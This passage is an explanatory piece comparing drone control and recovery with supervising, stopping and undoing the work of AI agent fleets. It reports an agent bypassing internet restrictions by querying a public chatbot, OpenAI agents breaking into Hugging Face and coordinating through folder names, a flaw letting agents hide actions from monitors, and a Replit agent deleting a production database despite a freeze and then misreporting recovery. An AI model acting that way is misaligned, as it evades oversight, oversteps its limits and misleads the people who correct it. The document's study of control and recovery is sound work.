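A stored plan can fail like any other software. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base but flew about 23 miles on the wrong course and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The New York Times' *Navy Drone Violated Washington Airspace* (2010) reported that the helicopter came within 40 miles of the capital. Operators eventually regained control and landed it safely. The Navy attributed the failure to a software problem that kept the aircraft from following its lost-link instructions, and grounded its other Fire Scouts.

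A US Air Force crew lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. A crewed American fighter shot it down with a missile over a remote area in the north because, the Air Force said at the time, it was on course to leave Afghan airspace. The Reaper's crew reportedly regained contact after the missile had destroyed the engine, and steered the aircraft into a mountainside.

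The Air Force had good reason not to wait, because nobody could have known that the link would return, and a crash in another country could have been much worse than the loss of one drone. The fighter could end the flight because it needed neither the Reaper's software nor its radio link. The Fire Scout's return plan depended on the drone's own software, so it failed when the crew needed it. A company should likewise have at least one way to stop an agent even if the agent and everything it controls have gone wrong.

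### When an AI agent loses contact

An agent usually has at least two links, one to its language model, which often runs on another company's servers, and one to its supervisor. If the link to the model fails, the agent can't decide on its next step and stops where it is, perhaps after closing an old customer account but before opening the new one. If the link to the supervisor fails and no developer has planned for it, the agent keeps working, like a drone whose only lost-link instruction is to continue.

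Silence is also harder for an agent to interpret than for a drone. A drone's controller sends signals automatically, so their absence means something is wrong with the link. An agent's supervisor may be silent because her computer has crashed or because she has nothing to add. A program on her computer could send a regular signal, but it would keep doing so after she had gone home. A company that wants agents to continue only while their supervisor is paying attention has to ask her to do something from time to time.

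### Cutting off an AI agent

A supervisor can stop an agent by ending its *process*, the running program that sends requests to the language model and carries out the model's commands. This stops that program immediately, but it doesn't stop other programs that the agent has started. The agent's credentials also remain valid, so anything else with a copy can still use them.

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from using other services even if its process keeps running, but not always immediately. Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a credential, so they reject a revoked one at once. Others check only the signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked credential until it expires. If the shop's billing service works this way and credentials last an hour, an agent whose credential is revoked at 2 pm may still be issuing refunds at 2:50.

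Cutting network access is useful when nobody knows which credentials an agent has. But a complete cut also blocks the supervisor's commands and the agent's logs, so companies tend to leave a few connections open. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication in its training systems. When it later had agents attack these systems, they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A company that relies on cutting network access therefore has to test the connections it leaves open as carefully as the block itself.

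All of these methods require someone to notice a problem first. A permission that expires unless a person renews it, which computer scientists call a *lease*, limits an agent even when nobody notices. If the manager gives an agent a 30-minute lease on the customer database and then loses contact, the agent can use the database for at most another 30 minutes. The database has to enforce the limit, because an agent could ignore a lease that it enforced itself.

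Leases can create more renewal requests than a supervisor can check. Fifty agents with separate 30-minute leases would send her 100 requests an hour, one every 36 seconds, and she would soon approve them without looking. If the agents are doing five jobs and she renews one lease for each job, she gets ten requests an hour and has time to check what the agents on each job have done. Automatic renewal would spare her those ten requests but would also remove the protection that leases provide.

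The length of the lease should depend on the permission. The shop might let an agent read product descriptions for a day at a time but issue refunds for only ten minutes. Short leases interrupt legitimate work when a supervisor is in a meeting and can't renew them. The software that runs the agent should check that the lease will outlast the next step, so that work isn't left half done. For example, it shouldn't start an eight-minute database change with six minutes left on the lease.

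### Why a stop may miss part of the fleet

Suppose the manager discovers at 2 pm that her agents have been writing emails with the wrong prices. She ends the orchestrator's process and believes she has stopped the job, but three subagents are still running on another computer. The orchestrator had also scheduled a second mailing for 2 am, which a separate program will send. An outside email company has already accepted 40,000 messages and delivered 12,000 of them.

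The software that runs a company's programs can even undo the stop. Many systems automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, because the usual cause is a crash. If the manager ends a subagent's process without going through that software, a new copy may start a few seconds later and take up the same task.

The order of her steps therefore matters. She should first block the job from creating agents, restarting programs or adding work to a queue. Then she can revoke its credentials, end its processes and delete its scheduled tasks. Finally, she can ask the email company to cancel the 28,000 messages it hasn't delivered. If she ends the processes first, restarted copies may do more work while she is looking for the others.

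She can do this quickly only if the software has given the job an identifier and attached it to every subagent, credential and queued task. A single command can then reach everything with that identifier. Otherwise she has to search several systems by hand while the mailing continues. The identifier must pass to subagents automatically, since an agent that can choose whether to label its subagents may leave some out.

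Seeing no running agents also doesn't prove that the job has stopped. She can check with the email company and in the shop's database whether requests are still arriving, which would also reveal a subagent missing from her list. Stopping the agents can't recall the 12,000 emails already delivered.

### The safe state halfway through a task

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but it doesn't define that state. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent monitoring doesn't equip regulators to step in when an agent's actions require it. The company that runs the agent therefore has to define the safe state itself, and the right one can change several times during a task.

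Suppose an agent is moving the shop's customer accounts to a new database. Before it begins, the safe state is to do nothing. Once it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 accounts, a sudden stop leaves the accounts split between two databases, and some customers may be unable to log in. After the last account has moved and passed a check, stopping is harmless again. Within a single database, engineers can group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. They usually can't do this when a task involves a bank, an email service and a warehouse, because each keeps its own records.

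Engineers can divide the task into steps that each end in an acceptable state. The agent could copy all the accounts while customers continue to use the old database, check the copies, and then switch everyone over. A stop during the copying would do little harm, because the old database would still work. The supervisor could use a recall, which lets the agent finish its current step, and reserve termination for an agent that is doing damage or doesn't respond.

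Control engineers also use an arrangement called Simplex, which Grosvenor and colleagues apply in GURU. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, with a simpler, verified one as backup. When the system nears the edge of its safe range, a decision module switches control to the backup. The shop could have an agent publish a new search page and a short fixed program monitor it. If more than 2 percent of searches fail, the program restores the old page. The program doesn't use a language model, so engineers can test it thoroughly beforehand. Simplex works best for dangers that a program can measure, and nobody can reliably measure whether an agent is about to offend an important customer.

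Stopping an agent can do more harm than letting it finish. An agent that is replacing stolen passwords may have changed only half of them, and stopping it would leave the thief with the other half. Or suppose a payroll agent has paid 180 of 300 employees when its supervisor gets an alert. Stopping it would cost about $3,000 in complaints and manual work, while letting it finish would cost $60,000 if the remaining payments are wrong. She should stop it if she thinks the chance that they are wrong is more than 5 percent, because 5 percent of $60,000 is $3,000. If the agent pays people in small batches, each with its own record, stopping between batches might cost only $300, which would lower the threshold to half a percent.

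The supervisor also has to decide what an agent should remember when it resumes. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a military system tracks a situation across several shifts and passes its observations and inferences to the next officer without saying which are which. A paused agent's notes can mix the two in the same way. They may record that a supplier agreed to a price when the agent only guessed this from a friendly email. Before the agent resumes work, the supervisor should have it recheck important facts, or give a new agent only the records that someone has verified.

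### Grounding a fleet

If one machine fails because of a fault that others may share, its owner may have to stop them all. General Atomics did this after one of its YFQ-42A prototypes for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme crashed on 6 April 2026. The crash injured no one. It happened shortly after take-off, which would have left a person little time to intervene. The company paused test flights of the type while it looked for the cause and set no date for resuming them, according to Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*.

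Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president explained that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for the prototype. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. Defense Daily's *YFQ-42A Dark Merlin Resumes Flight Tests for CCA Program* reports that ground tests had continued during the pause, and that an Air Force colonel stressed that only flight testing had stopped, not the programme.

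AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, apparently because of the breaches. It stopped particular kinds of work, not whole models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

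The pause that OpenAI described on 20 July affected only its long-running model. After the Hugging Face incident that month, the company imposed a wider pause on its most advanced models, covering research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately, letting some resume under new controls and holding the rest until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had priority. By 18 August, when OpenAI described these steps, it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

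A broader stop followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run was looking for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports. OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

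The monitoring produced an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was in the highest category, the August rule called for a pause within 30 minutes unless the teams could show it was a false alarm, so OpenAI would have exceeded its own limit by about two hours. Detection worked well enough, so the weakness was in the steps between a person seeing the alert and the agent stopping.

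OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when the affected run stopped. Most of the work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI decided to pause everything else later, according to its earlier report.

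Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. The company fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That is a fairly modest claim, since a route that takes more effort could still exist. OpenAI had to run capable agents to test its defences, whereas aircraft engineers can investigate a crash while the rest of the fleet is grounded.

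The training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards justify it but has not explained what would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company now counts high-compute attacks of this kind as part of the evidence for deciding whether training can proceed, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would work somewhat like a lease, since a run would need a current justification to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists pausing internal training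 as one way the company controls the pace of development.

OpenAI largely judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

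## Recovering aircraft and undoing agents' work

Grounding a fleet or stopping an agent prevents further harm, but it doesn't get a damaged drone home or correct a record the agent has already changed. Air forces plan recovery before take-off as part of the mission. People who run AI agents need a similar plan, mostly for undoing what the agents have done.

### What an air force gets back

A force that recovers a drone can use it again and retrieve its recordings. A jet's sensors and software usually produce far more data than its radio link can carry, so the best evidence of why the software chose one manoeuvre over another may exist only on board. Mechanics can also look for damage the sensors missed, such as a crack in a wing. Someone then decides whether to fly the aircraft again, repair it or use it for spare parts.

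The simplest way to recover a drone is to land it on a runway, which is gentle on the aircraft. But a runway can't move, so an enemy knows where to aim. Parachutes avoid this problem. The XQ-58, the type that flew in the workload test at Eglin, can take off from a launcher with rocket boosters and come down under a parachute, with airbags to soften the impact. The landing can still damage the aircraft, as happened to one XQ-58 in October 2019, and a crew has to fetch it.

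A larger aircraft can also catch a drone in the air. American aircrews used to catch film capsules from spy satellites as the capsules drifted down under parachutes. Catching a drone that is flying under power is harder, because the drone has to hold its position in the turbulent air behind the larger aircraft.

### One catch in the air

DARPA started its Gremlins programme in 2015 to launch groups of cheap drones from aircraft and retrieve them in flight. DARPA's *Friendly “Gremlins” Could Enable Cheaper, More Effective, Distributed Air Operations* (2015) describes a drone that would last for about 20 uses. It was meant to avoid both the cost of a missile, which destroys its engine and electronics on every mission, and the cost of maintaining a conventional aircraft for decades. The programme's goal was to recover four drones within 30 minutes and have them ready to fly again within 24 hours.

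*Gremlins Air Vehicles* (2022), by the drone's developer, Dynetics, explains how a recovery works. An operator orders the drone to meet a C-130 transport aircraft, and it takes up a position behind the C-130 by itself. Once engineers in a control room are satisfied, the drone moves closer to a capture device towed below and behind the C-130. A person then orders the capture, and the system closes the last gap on its own. The drone's engine stops, its wing folds, and the crew reels it into the cargo bay. People decide when each stage begins, much as the commander of the CCAST robot swarm released each phase of a plan.

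In flights that began in October 2020, the team tried nine times to catch three drones and failed each time, though DARPA (2020) reported that the drones came within inches of connecting. The drones moved more than expected relative to the capture device, and all three came down by parachute. Dynetics then changed the autopilot software so that the drone responded faster and handled delays better.

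The Gremlins team caught a drone in midair on 29 October 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *A mothership finally recovers DARPA's 'Gremlins' drone* (2021). The team refurbished the drone and flew it again two days later, but couldn't catch it a second time, so it landed on the ground. DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021) describes the turnaround as "within 24 working-hours", a looser standard than the original 24 hours.

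Dynetics had built five drones and lost two. One drone's main parachute failed to come out, and the other drone had a power fault in flight that left no time to release its parachute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test* reports a DARPA spokesperson's claim that the remaining three were enough to prove mathematically that the system could recover four in half an hour. That calculation would need a reliable success rate for catches, which a single catch can't provide. The five drones had flown for 17.3 hours in total, which is also too little to show that one would survive 20 missions. Almost five years after the catch, Warwick reported in *GA-ASI Moves Small UAS Aerial Launch And Recovery Closer To Reality* that nobody had put the capability into operational use.

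### What a commander will risk

Even unreliable recovery can save money. Suppose a drone costs $1 million, needs $50,000 of work for each flight and can fly up to 20 times. If *q* is the chance of losing it on any one flight, the average number of flights it makes is:

(1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰)/*q*

With no losses, the drone makes 20 flights at a cost of $100,000 per flight. If the force loses 5 percent of drones per flight, the drone averages 12.8 flights at about $128,000 per flight. At 25 percent, it averages about four flights at about $300,000 per flight. If a single-use drone could do the same job for $300,000, recovery would save money as long as fewer than about one flight in four ended in a loss.

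The cost of a loss also affects which tasks a commander accepts. If a task carries a 5 percent chance of losing the aircraft, the average loss is $1 million for a $20 million uncrewed jet. For a $100 million fighter, it is $5 million, plus a substantial risk to the pilot's life. A commander might reasonably send the uncrewed jet on a task too dangerous for the fighter. But the aircraft's price can understate the loss if an enemy could learn secrets from the wreckage.

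Test programmes plan for losses too. Dynetics' programme manager said the company had built five drones because it might lose some. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, defended taking risks in testing to avoid taking them in operations, Breaking Defense reported.

### An agent's effects outlast it

A company can restart a failed AI agent in seconds, so recovery mostly means dealing with what the agent has changed in databases, bank accounts and other people's inboxes.

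*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of its earlier state. Whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of every change to a public web page could meet the first condition, but the third would not be met if customers had already read the changed page.

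If an action fails these conditions, a *compensating action* may still offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. If nothing can reasonably offset it, the action is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible, which suggests that agents often have tools whose effects nobody can undo. These ratings are drafts, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated most of the other tools as harder to undo than the drafts had.

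The same action can be recoverable in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a simple form. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text from a more elaborate editor.

### Four ways to limit or undo a change

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. To make one, software pauses the agent between steps, saves its instructions and memory along with the files and databases it can change, and labels them as one set. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's state together with the files and databases so that they match. If a company restored only the files, the agent's memory might include a correction that the files no longer contained.

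A checkpoint can't include the records of a bank or an email provider. If a company restores a checkpoint from before its agent paid a supplier, the agent will have no record of the payment and may pay again. The company therefore needs to keep a separate list of the agent's outside actions and never roll that list back.

An agent can work on an *isolated working copy* of the files or database, which keeps its mistakes out of the real system. A person or program then compares the copy with the original and either accepts the changes or deletes the copy. Sumner's agents, for example, worked on separate copies of the Bun code. The original may change in the meantime, so someone may have to reconcile the two versions. Any emails the agent sends will still go out unless a developer has replaced the email service with a dummy.

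*Rollback* returns the real system to an earlier state. The supervisor first stops everything that could write to the system and saves a copy of the damaged state as evidence. She then restores the last checkpoint from before the mistake, puts back any good changes made since then, and tests the result. Choosing the checkpoint can go wrong, and an agent that keeps no lessons from its mistake may repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) examines five attempts by an agent that rolls back its work but keeps what it learned from the failure. Two of the attempts failed, exposing problems with the choice of checkpoint and with the lessons the agent drew.

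Compensating actions come from a 1987 database technique called a *saga*. Developers divide a long job into steps and pair each step with an action that offsets it. Software records each step as it finishes. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. POLAR itself works out a recovery sequence before an action runs, so that a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action. But it checks the sequence only against the current state and doesn't simulate everything the action would change. For instance, reopening a customer's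 account might look like a sound way to undo closing it, even if closing it would trigger the deletion of the customer's files.

### Three hundred lamps

Suppose an online shop orders 30 lamps at $20 each, and its agent misreads the delivery note as 300. The agent emails the 200 people on the waiting list to promise each a lamp. It then pays the supplier $6,000 instead of $600 and enters 300 lamps in the stock database. An hour later, a program that compares deliveries with orders detects the mistake.

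| Step | Way to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 300 lamps in the database | Roll back to the old figure, then enter 30 | Nothing, if nobody has used the figure |
| Pay the supplier $6,000 | Compensate by getting $5,400 back or a credit on the next order | A delay, perhaps a bank fee, and a record of both transactions |
| Email 200 customers | Neither | 200 people have received a promise the shop can't keep |

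The shop can send a correction, but a customer may already have cancelled an order elsewhere. If the email had included other customers' addresses, a correction would not help.

The agent carried out the steps in the worst order. It should have updated the database first and run the comparison immediately. The comparison would have failed, the agent could have restored the old figure, and neither the payment nor the email would have gone out. In general, an agent should take the steps it can roll back first, then those it can compensate for, and then the irreversible ones, and it should run a check before moving from one category to the next.

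Reordering has limits. A supplier may insist on payment before shipping, so the payment has to come before the delivery count. Reordering also helps little if no check would detect the error. A language model asked to reread the same blurred delivery note might misread it again, so the comparison should use a separate record, such as the original purchase order.

### When others have used the wrong figure

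Now suppose the stock figure stays wrong for two hours. During that time a sales agent sells 45 lamps, a purchasing agent cancels an order for 100 more, and a pricing agent cuts the price from $40 to $30 to clear the apparent surplus. Restoring the morning's copy of the database would correct the stock figure but erase the records of the 45 sales, even though the customers have paid.

The manager has to correct each consequence separately. She can send 30 lamps and offer the other 15 customers a refund or a later delivery. She can raise the price for new customers, but should honour the $30 price for those who have already paid it. The supplier may have sold the other 100 lamps to someone else.

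To find all this, she needs to know which agents *read* the wrong figure, but many logs record only changes. The pricing agent never changed the stock figure, so a search for changes to it would miss the price cut. The shop could limit the spread by marking the figure as provisional until someone has counted the lamps, and by stopping other agents from using provisional figures. It would then lose some sales while it waits for the count.

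Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler version of this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and software tried to undo only the agent's change. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged, so the later edit was preserved.

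They found the same problem in Git, a tool that records versions of code. When a colleague saved a version after the agent's, the command to undo the latest version removed the colleague's from the history and kept the agent's. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it later. The database then matched its original state, so a program that checked only for a match would have reported a successful recovery.

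These were small local tests in which one edit finished before the next began. Agents in a fleet can edit at the same time, which would probably make recovery harder.

### A database that the agent said was gone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which sells online programming tools. The agent deleted the application's production database, which contained real records, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze and told it not to make changes without permission. By his account, the records covered 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

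When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway and reported that it worked. The main evidence is his public posts, which don't establish whether every record was restored exactly.

The agent was wrong about something Lemkin could test. The opposite mistake could have been worse, because someone who wrongly believes that a database has a backup may let an agent take much greater risks with it. A supervisor should therefore get recovery information from the backup system itself and confirm it with a test. Passi and Singh similarly describe an agent's explanation of its own actions as poor evidence, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

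Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He pointed out that users could restore a whole project from a backup. Separating the databases matters most, because an agent that works on a copy can delete it without losing any customer's data.

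### How often recovery works in tests

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent charges a customer $1,200, the connection drops, and the agent can't tell whether the charge went through. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. The researchers matched each trial with a fault-free run to separate agents that recovered badly from agents that couldn't do the task.

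Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the fault-free runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the trials whose matching fault-free run had succeeded. The larger commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79 percent of fault-free runs, but with plain retries they recovered in only about 21 percent of the trials they could complete without the fault.

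The best remedy was to have the services, rather than the agent, catch repeated requests. A service can require a unique number with each request and, if the same number arrives twice, return the first result without repeating the action. When every service in the test did this, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97.2 percent. Attaching these numbers to requests had helped much less in the original set-up because few of the services supported them.

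Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With plain retries, the commercial models recovered in 78 percent of trials if the fault came before anything had changed. If it came halfway through a change, three of the four methods never succeeded. The fourth, which checked the outside service before trying again, recovered in 26 percent of trials, and all of those recoveries were in one of the four tasks. In the other three tasks, the agent either couldn't see what was half-finished or had no permitted way to repair it.

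*UndoBench* didn't test checkpoints or compensating actions. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment or cloud service, and this is also the main difficulty in practice. The results come from 12 simulated tasks with one fault at a time, so the percentages could change considerably with other tasks.

Rollback has done better where software can restore everything the agent has changed. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), software returned the agent's conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn. After each type of tool failure late in a job, one version of this rollback completed 27 of 30 goals and another completed 29. The first version used 20 percent less energy per successful goal than restarting the whole job. The models and tasks differ from those in *UndoBench*, so the figures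 aren't directly comparable, but both studies suggest that recovery depends heavily on what the agent has changed.

### Inspecting an agent before it works again

According to Defense One (2026), the company and the Air Force investigated the YFQ-42A crash together, and technical authorities had to endorse the software changes before flights resumed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reported that the pause lasted about six weeks. The jet was a total loss, so the investigators found the cause without an intact aircraft. After its power fault, the Gremlins team similarly diagnosed the problem, fixed it, got permission to fly again and confirmed the fix on a later flight.

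To inspect an AI agent, the company should first save the agent's instructions, memory, model version, tools, permissions and action log, along with the data it read. Passi and Singh warn that these records are often scattered across a system. They recommend that organisations using agents secure a right to the relevant records and to an independent review, because some of the evidence may belong to the agent's supplier.

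Investigators then look for the cause by running the agent again on an isolated copy, starting from the checkpoint before the failure. They can change one thing at a time. If a clearer delivery note fixes the lamp error, the problem was in how the agent read the document. If the error persists, they can try another model or different instructions. Rerunning an agent is easier than repeating an aircraft crash to test a theory. Copies of an agent also don't wear out individually, so what investigators learn from one applies to the rest.

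An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so a single successful run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If a fault occurs in 10 percent of runs, there is a 12 percent chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. Investigators would need 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, or about 300 if the fault occurs in 1 percent of runs.

Before seeing any test results, the company should set the conditions for returning the agent to service. For the lamp agent, these might be a known cause, 300 clean runs with varied delivery notes, a working check against purchase orders, and approval from someone who didn't build the agent. The agent could at first update stock but not pay suppliers, then regain permission to pay them after a month without errors. If nobody can find the cause, the company can still use the agent for jobs where the same failure would do little harm.

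### Whether good recovery justifies looser supervision

If a company can undo mistakes cheaply, it seems wasteful to have a person check every action. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *r* the chance that recovery works, *c* the cost of a successful recovery and *H* the harm if recovery fails. The average loss per action is:

*p*(*rc* + (1 − *r*)*H*)

Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions are wrong, a successful recovery costs $100, and a failed one costs $10,000. Human review costs $5 per action and catches half the errors.

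| Chance that recovery works | Average loss per action without review | Saved by a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $3.98 | $1.99 |
| 95% | $11.90 | $5.95 |
| 50% | $101.00 | $50.50 |

When recovery works 99 percent of the time, the review costs more than it saves, so the company would be right to drop it. Below about 96 percent, the review saves more than it costs. Few companies know their own recovery rate that precisely, and the *UndoBench* results show that an agent's ordinary success rate can badly mislead them about it.

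The chance of recovery also depends on supervision. The shop could have corrected its stock figure easily after one minute, but not after two hours, because other agents had used the figure by then. If the company drops both the review and the monitoring because it has good backups, it will find mistakes later and the backups will be less useful. Good recovery is therefore a reasonable argument for fewer approvals beforehand, provided someone still notices errors quickly.

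Another weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that the losses fall on different people. When a commander loses an uncrewed jet, the force that chose to risk it bears much of the loss. An agent's mistakes often harm customers or strangers, who gain little from the time the company saves. Restoring the company's database from a backup does not help a person whose medical records an agent has sent to the wrong address.

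Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. To test whether it can relax its approvals, a company can plant a harmless error in a copy of its systems, let other agents work there for a few hours, and then ask the people on duty to repair the error and its effects without losing the good work done since. If they can't, the company should keep the approvals.

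## Communication among agents and failures they share

A supervisor can test every agent separately and still not know how the fleet will behave. Agents use the same files and services, so one agent's work can obstruct another's. Agents can also pass errors and plans to each other in messages, and copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In the lamp shop, one wrong stock figure led three other agents to sell, cancel and discount the wrong goods, although each did its own job correctly.

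### Messages chosen in advance

The designers of a drone swarm decide before the flight what information the vehicles can exchange. In the CCAST swarm, according to Adams and colleagues, each vehicle reports to the dispatcher its position, its condition, and any obstacles or objects of interest it has found. For some tactics, the dispatcher prevents conflicts by choosing which vehicle goes where. For others, the vehicles receive one another's positions and avoid each other. They can also swap jobs when a battery runs low.

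A drone with this vocabulary can report a wall, but it can't propose a new mission or persuade another drone to abandon its building. The main weakness is that a drone can drop out of contact when it flies behind a building, because the vehicles communicate over a mobile-phone-type network that needs a clear line of sight to the base station.

AI agents can send one another any sentence, so they can deal with problems, but also make plans, that no designer foresaw.

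### How working drones block one another

DARPA deliberately kept the launch zone small as the swarms grew during the OFFSET exercises. Brown and Adams explain that the CCAST team placed its vehicles 5 metres apart on the ground to allow for positioning errors of that size. In a square grid, the team's 139 drones would fill an area about 55 metres on each side. Halving the spacing would reduce the area to a quarter, but the gaps would then be only half the possible positioning error.

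A drone is blocked when it can't plan a path past other vehicles, buildings or obstacles. This can happen over the launch zone, on the way to a building or close to it. Congestion can make itself worse. Blocked drones drain their batteries by hovering, so they turn back sooner. They then meet other drones taking off, which makes the space over the launch zone more crowded. None of these drones is faulty, and each is avoiding collisions as designed.

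Adding vehicles to a fleet can eventually reduce the total work it does. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which each robot achieved less as its swarm grew. The swarm's total output still rose at first, but it fell once the swarm passed a certain size.

The CCAST team could reduce the crowding by giving a drone several buildings in a row, so that it crossed the launch zone less often. Other remedies had greater drawbacks. For example, drones could circle in a queue before landing, but each would have to reserve some battery power for the wait and would spend less time on its task. Before the final exercise, the team used its simulator to compare launch layouts, safety distances and mission plans, which takes far fewer resources than discovering a jam with 139 real drones.

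### The same jams in software

Conflicting edits are the nearest equivalent for AI agents. If two agents change the same line of a file, software usually detects the conflict. It may miss the conflict when one agent renames a function while another, working in a different file, adds a call to the old name. Each agent's tests pass, but the program fails when someone combines their work.

Agents also compete for shared resources. Suppose a payment company's test service accepts 100 requests a minute, and 50 agents each send three a minute. Fifty requests fail in the first minute. If the agents retry these and keep sending new ones, 100 requests fail in the second minute and 500 in the tenth. The agents look busy and cost money, like hovering drones, while their work falls further behind. Agents can also stop completely. One may lock the product list and wait for the price list while another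 locks the price list and waits for the product list.

A company should therefore measure the whole fleet's output as it grows. Suppose every agent loses 1 percent of its output for each agent in the fleet. Twenty-five agents then do the work of about 19, and 50 do the work of 25, but 75 do the work of only about 19. A fan-out calculation would not show this drop, because the supervisor might have enough time for all 75.

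In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined records of failed work by groups of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor design of the system or its instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix these problems. Newer models probably fail less often than the ones in the study, but a more capable agent can still overwrite another agent's file.

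### What OpenAI's agents had been told to do

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards its public products have so that it could measure the models' full ability.

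Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Some agents could keep working for days. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, among other abilities.

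### A message board that nobody had planned

The agents could install software from a shared internal store, where they could also create folders. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

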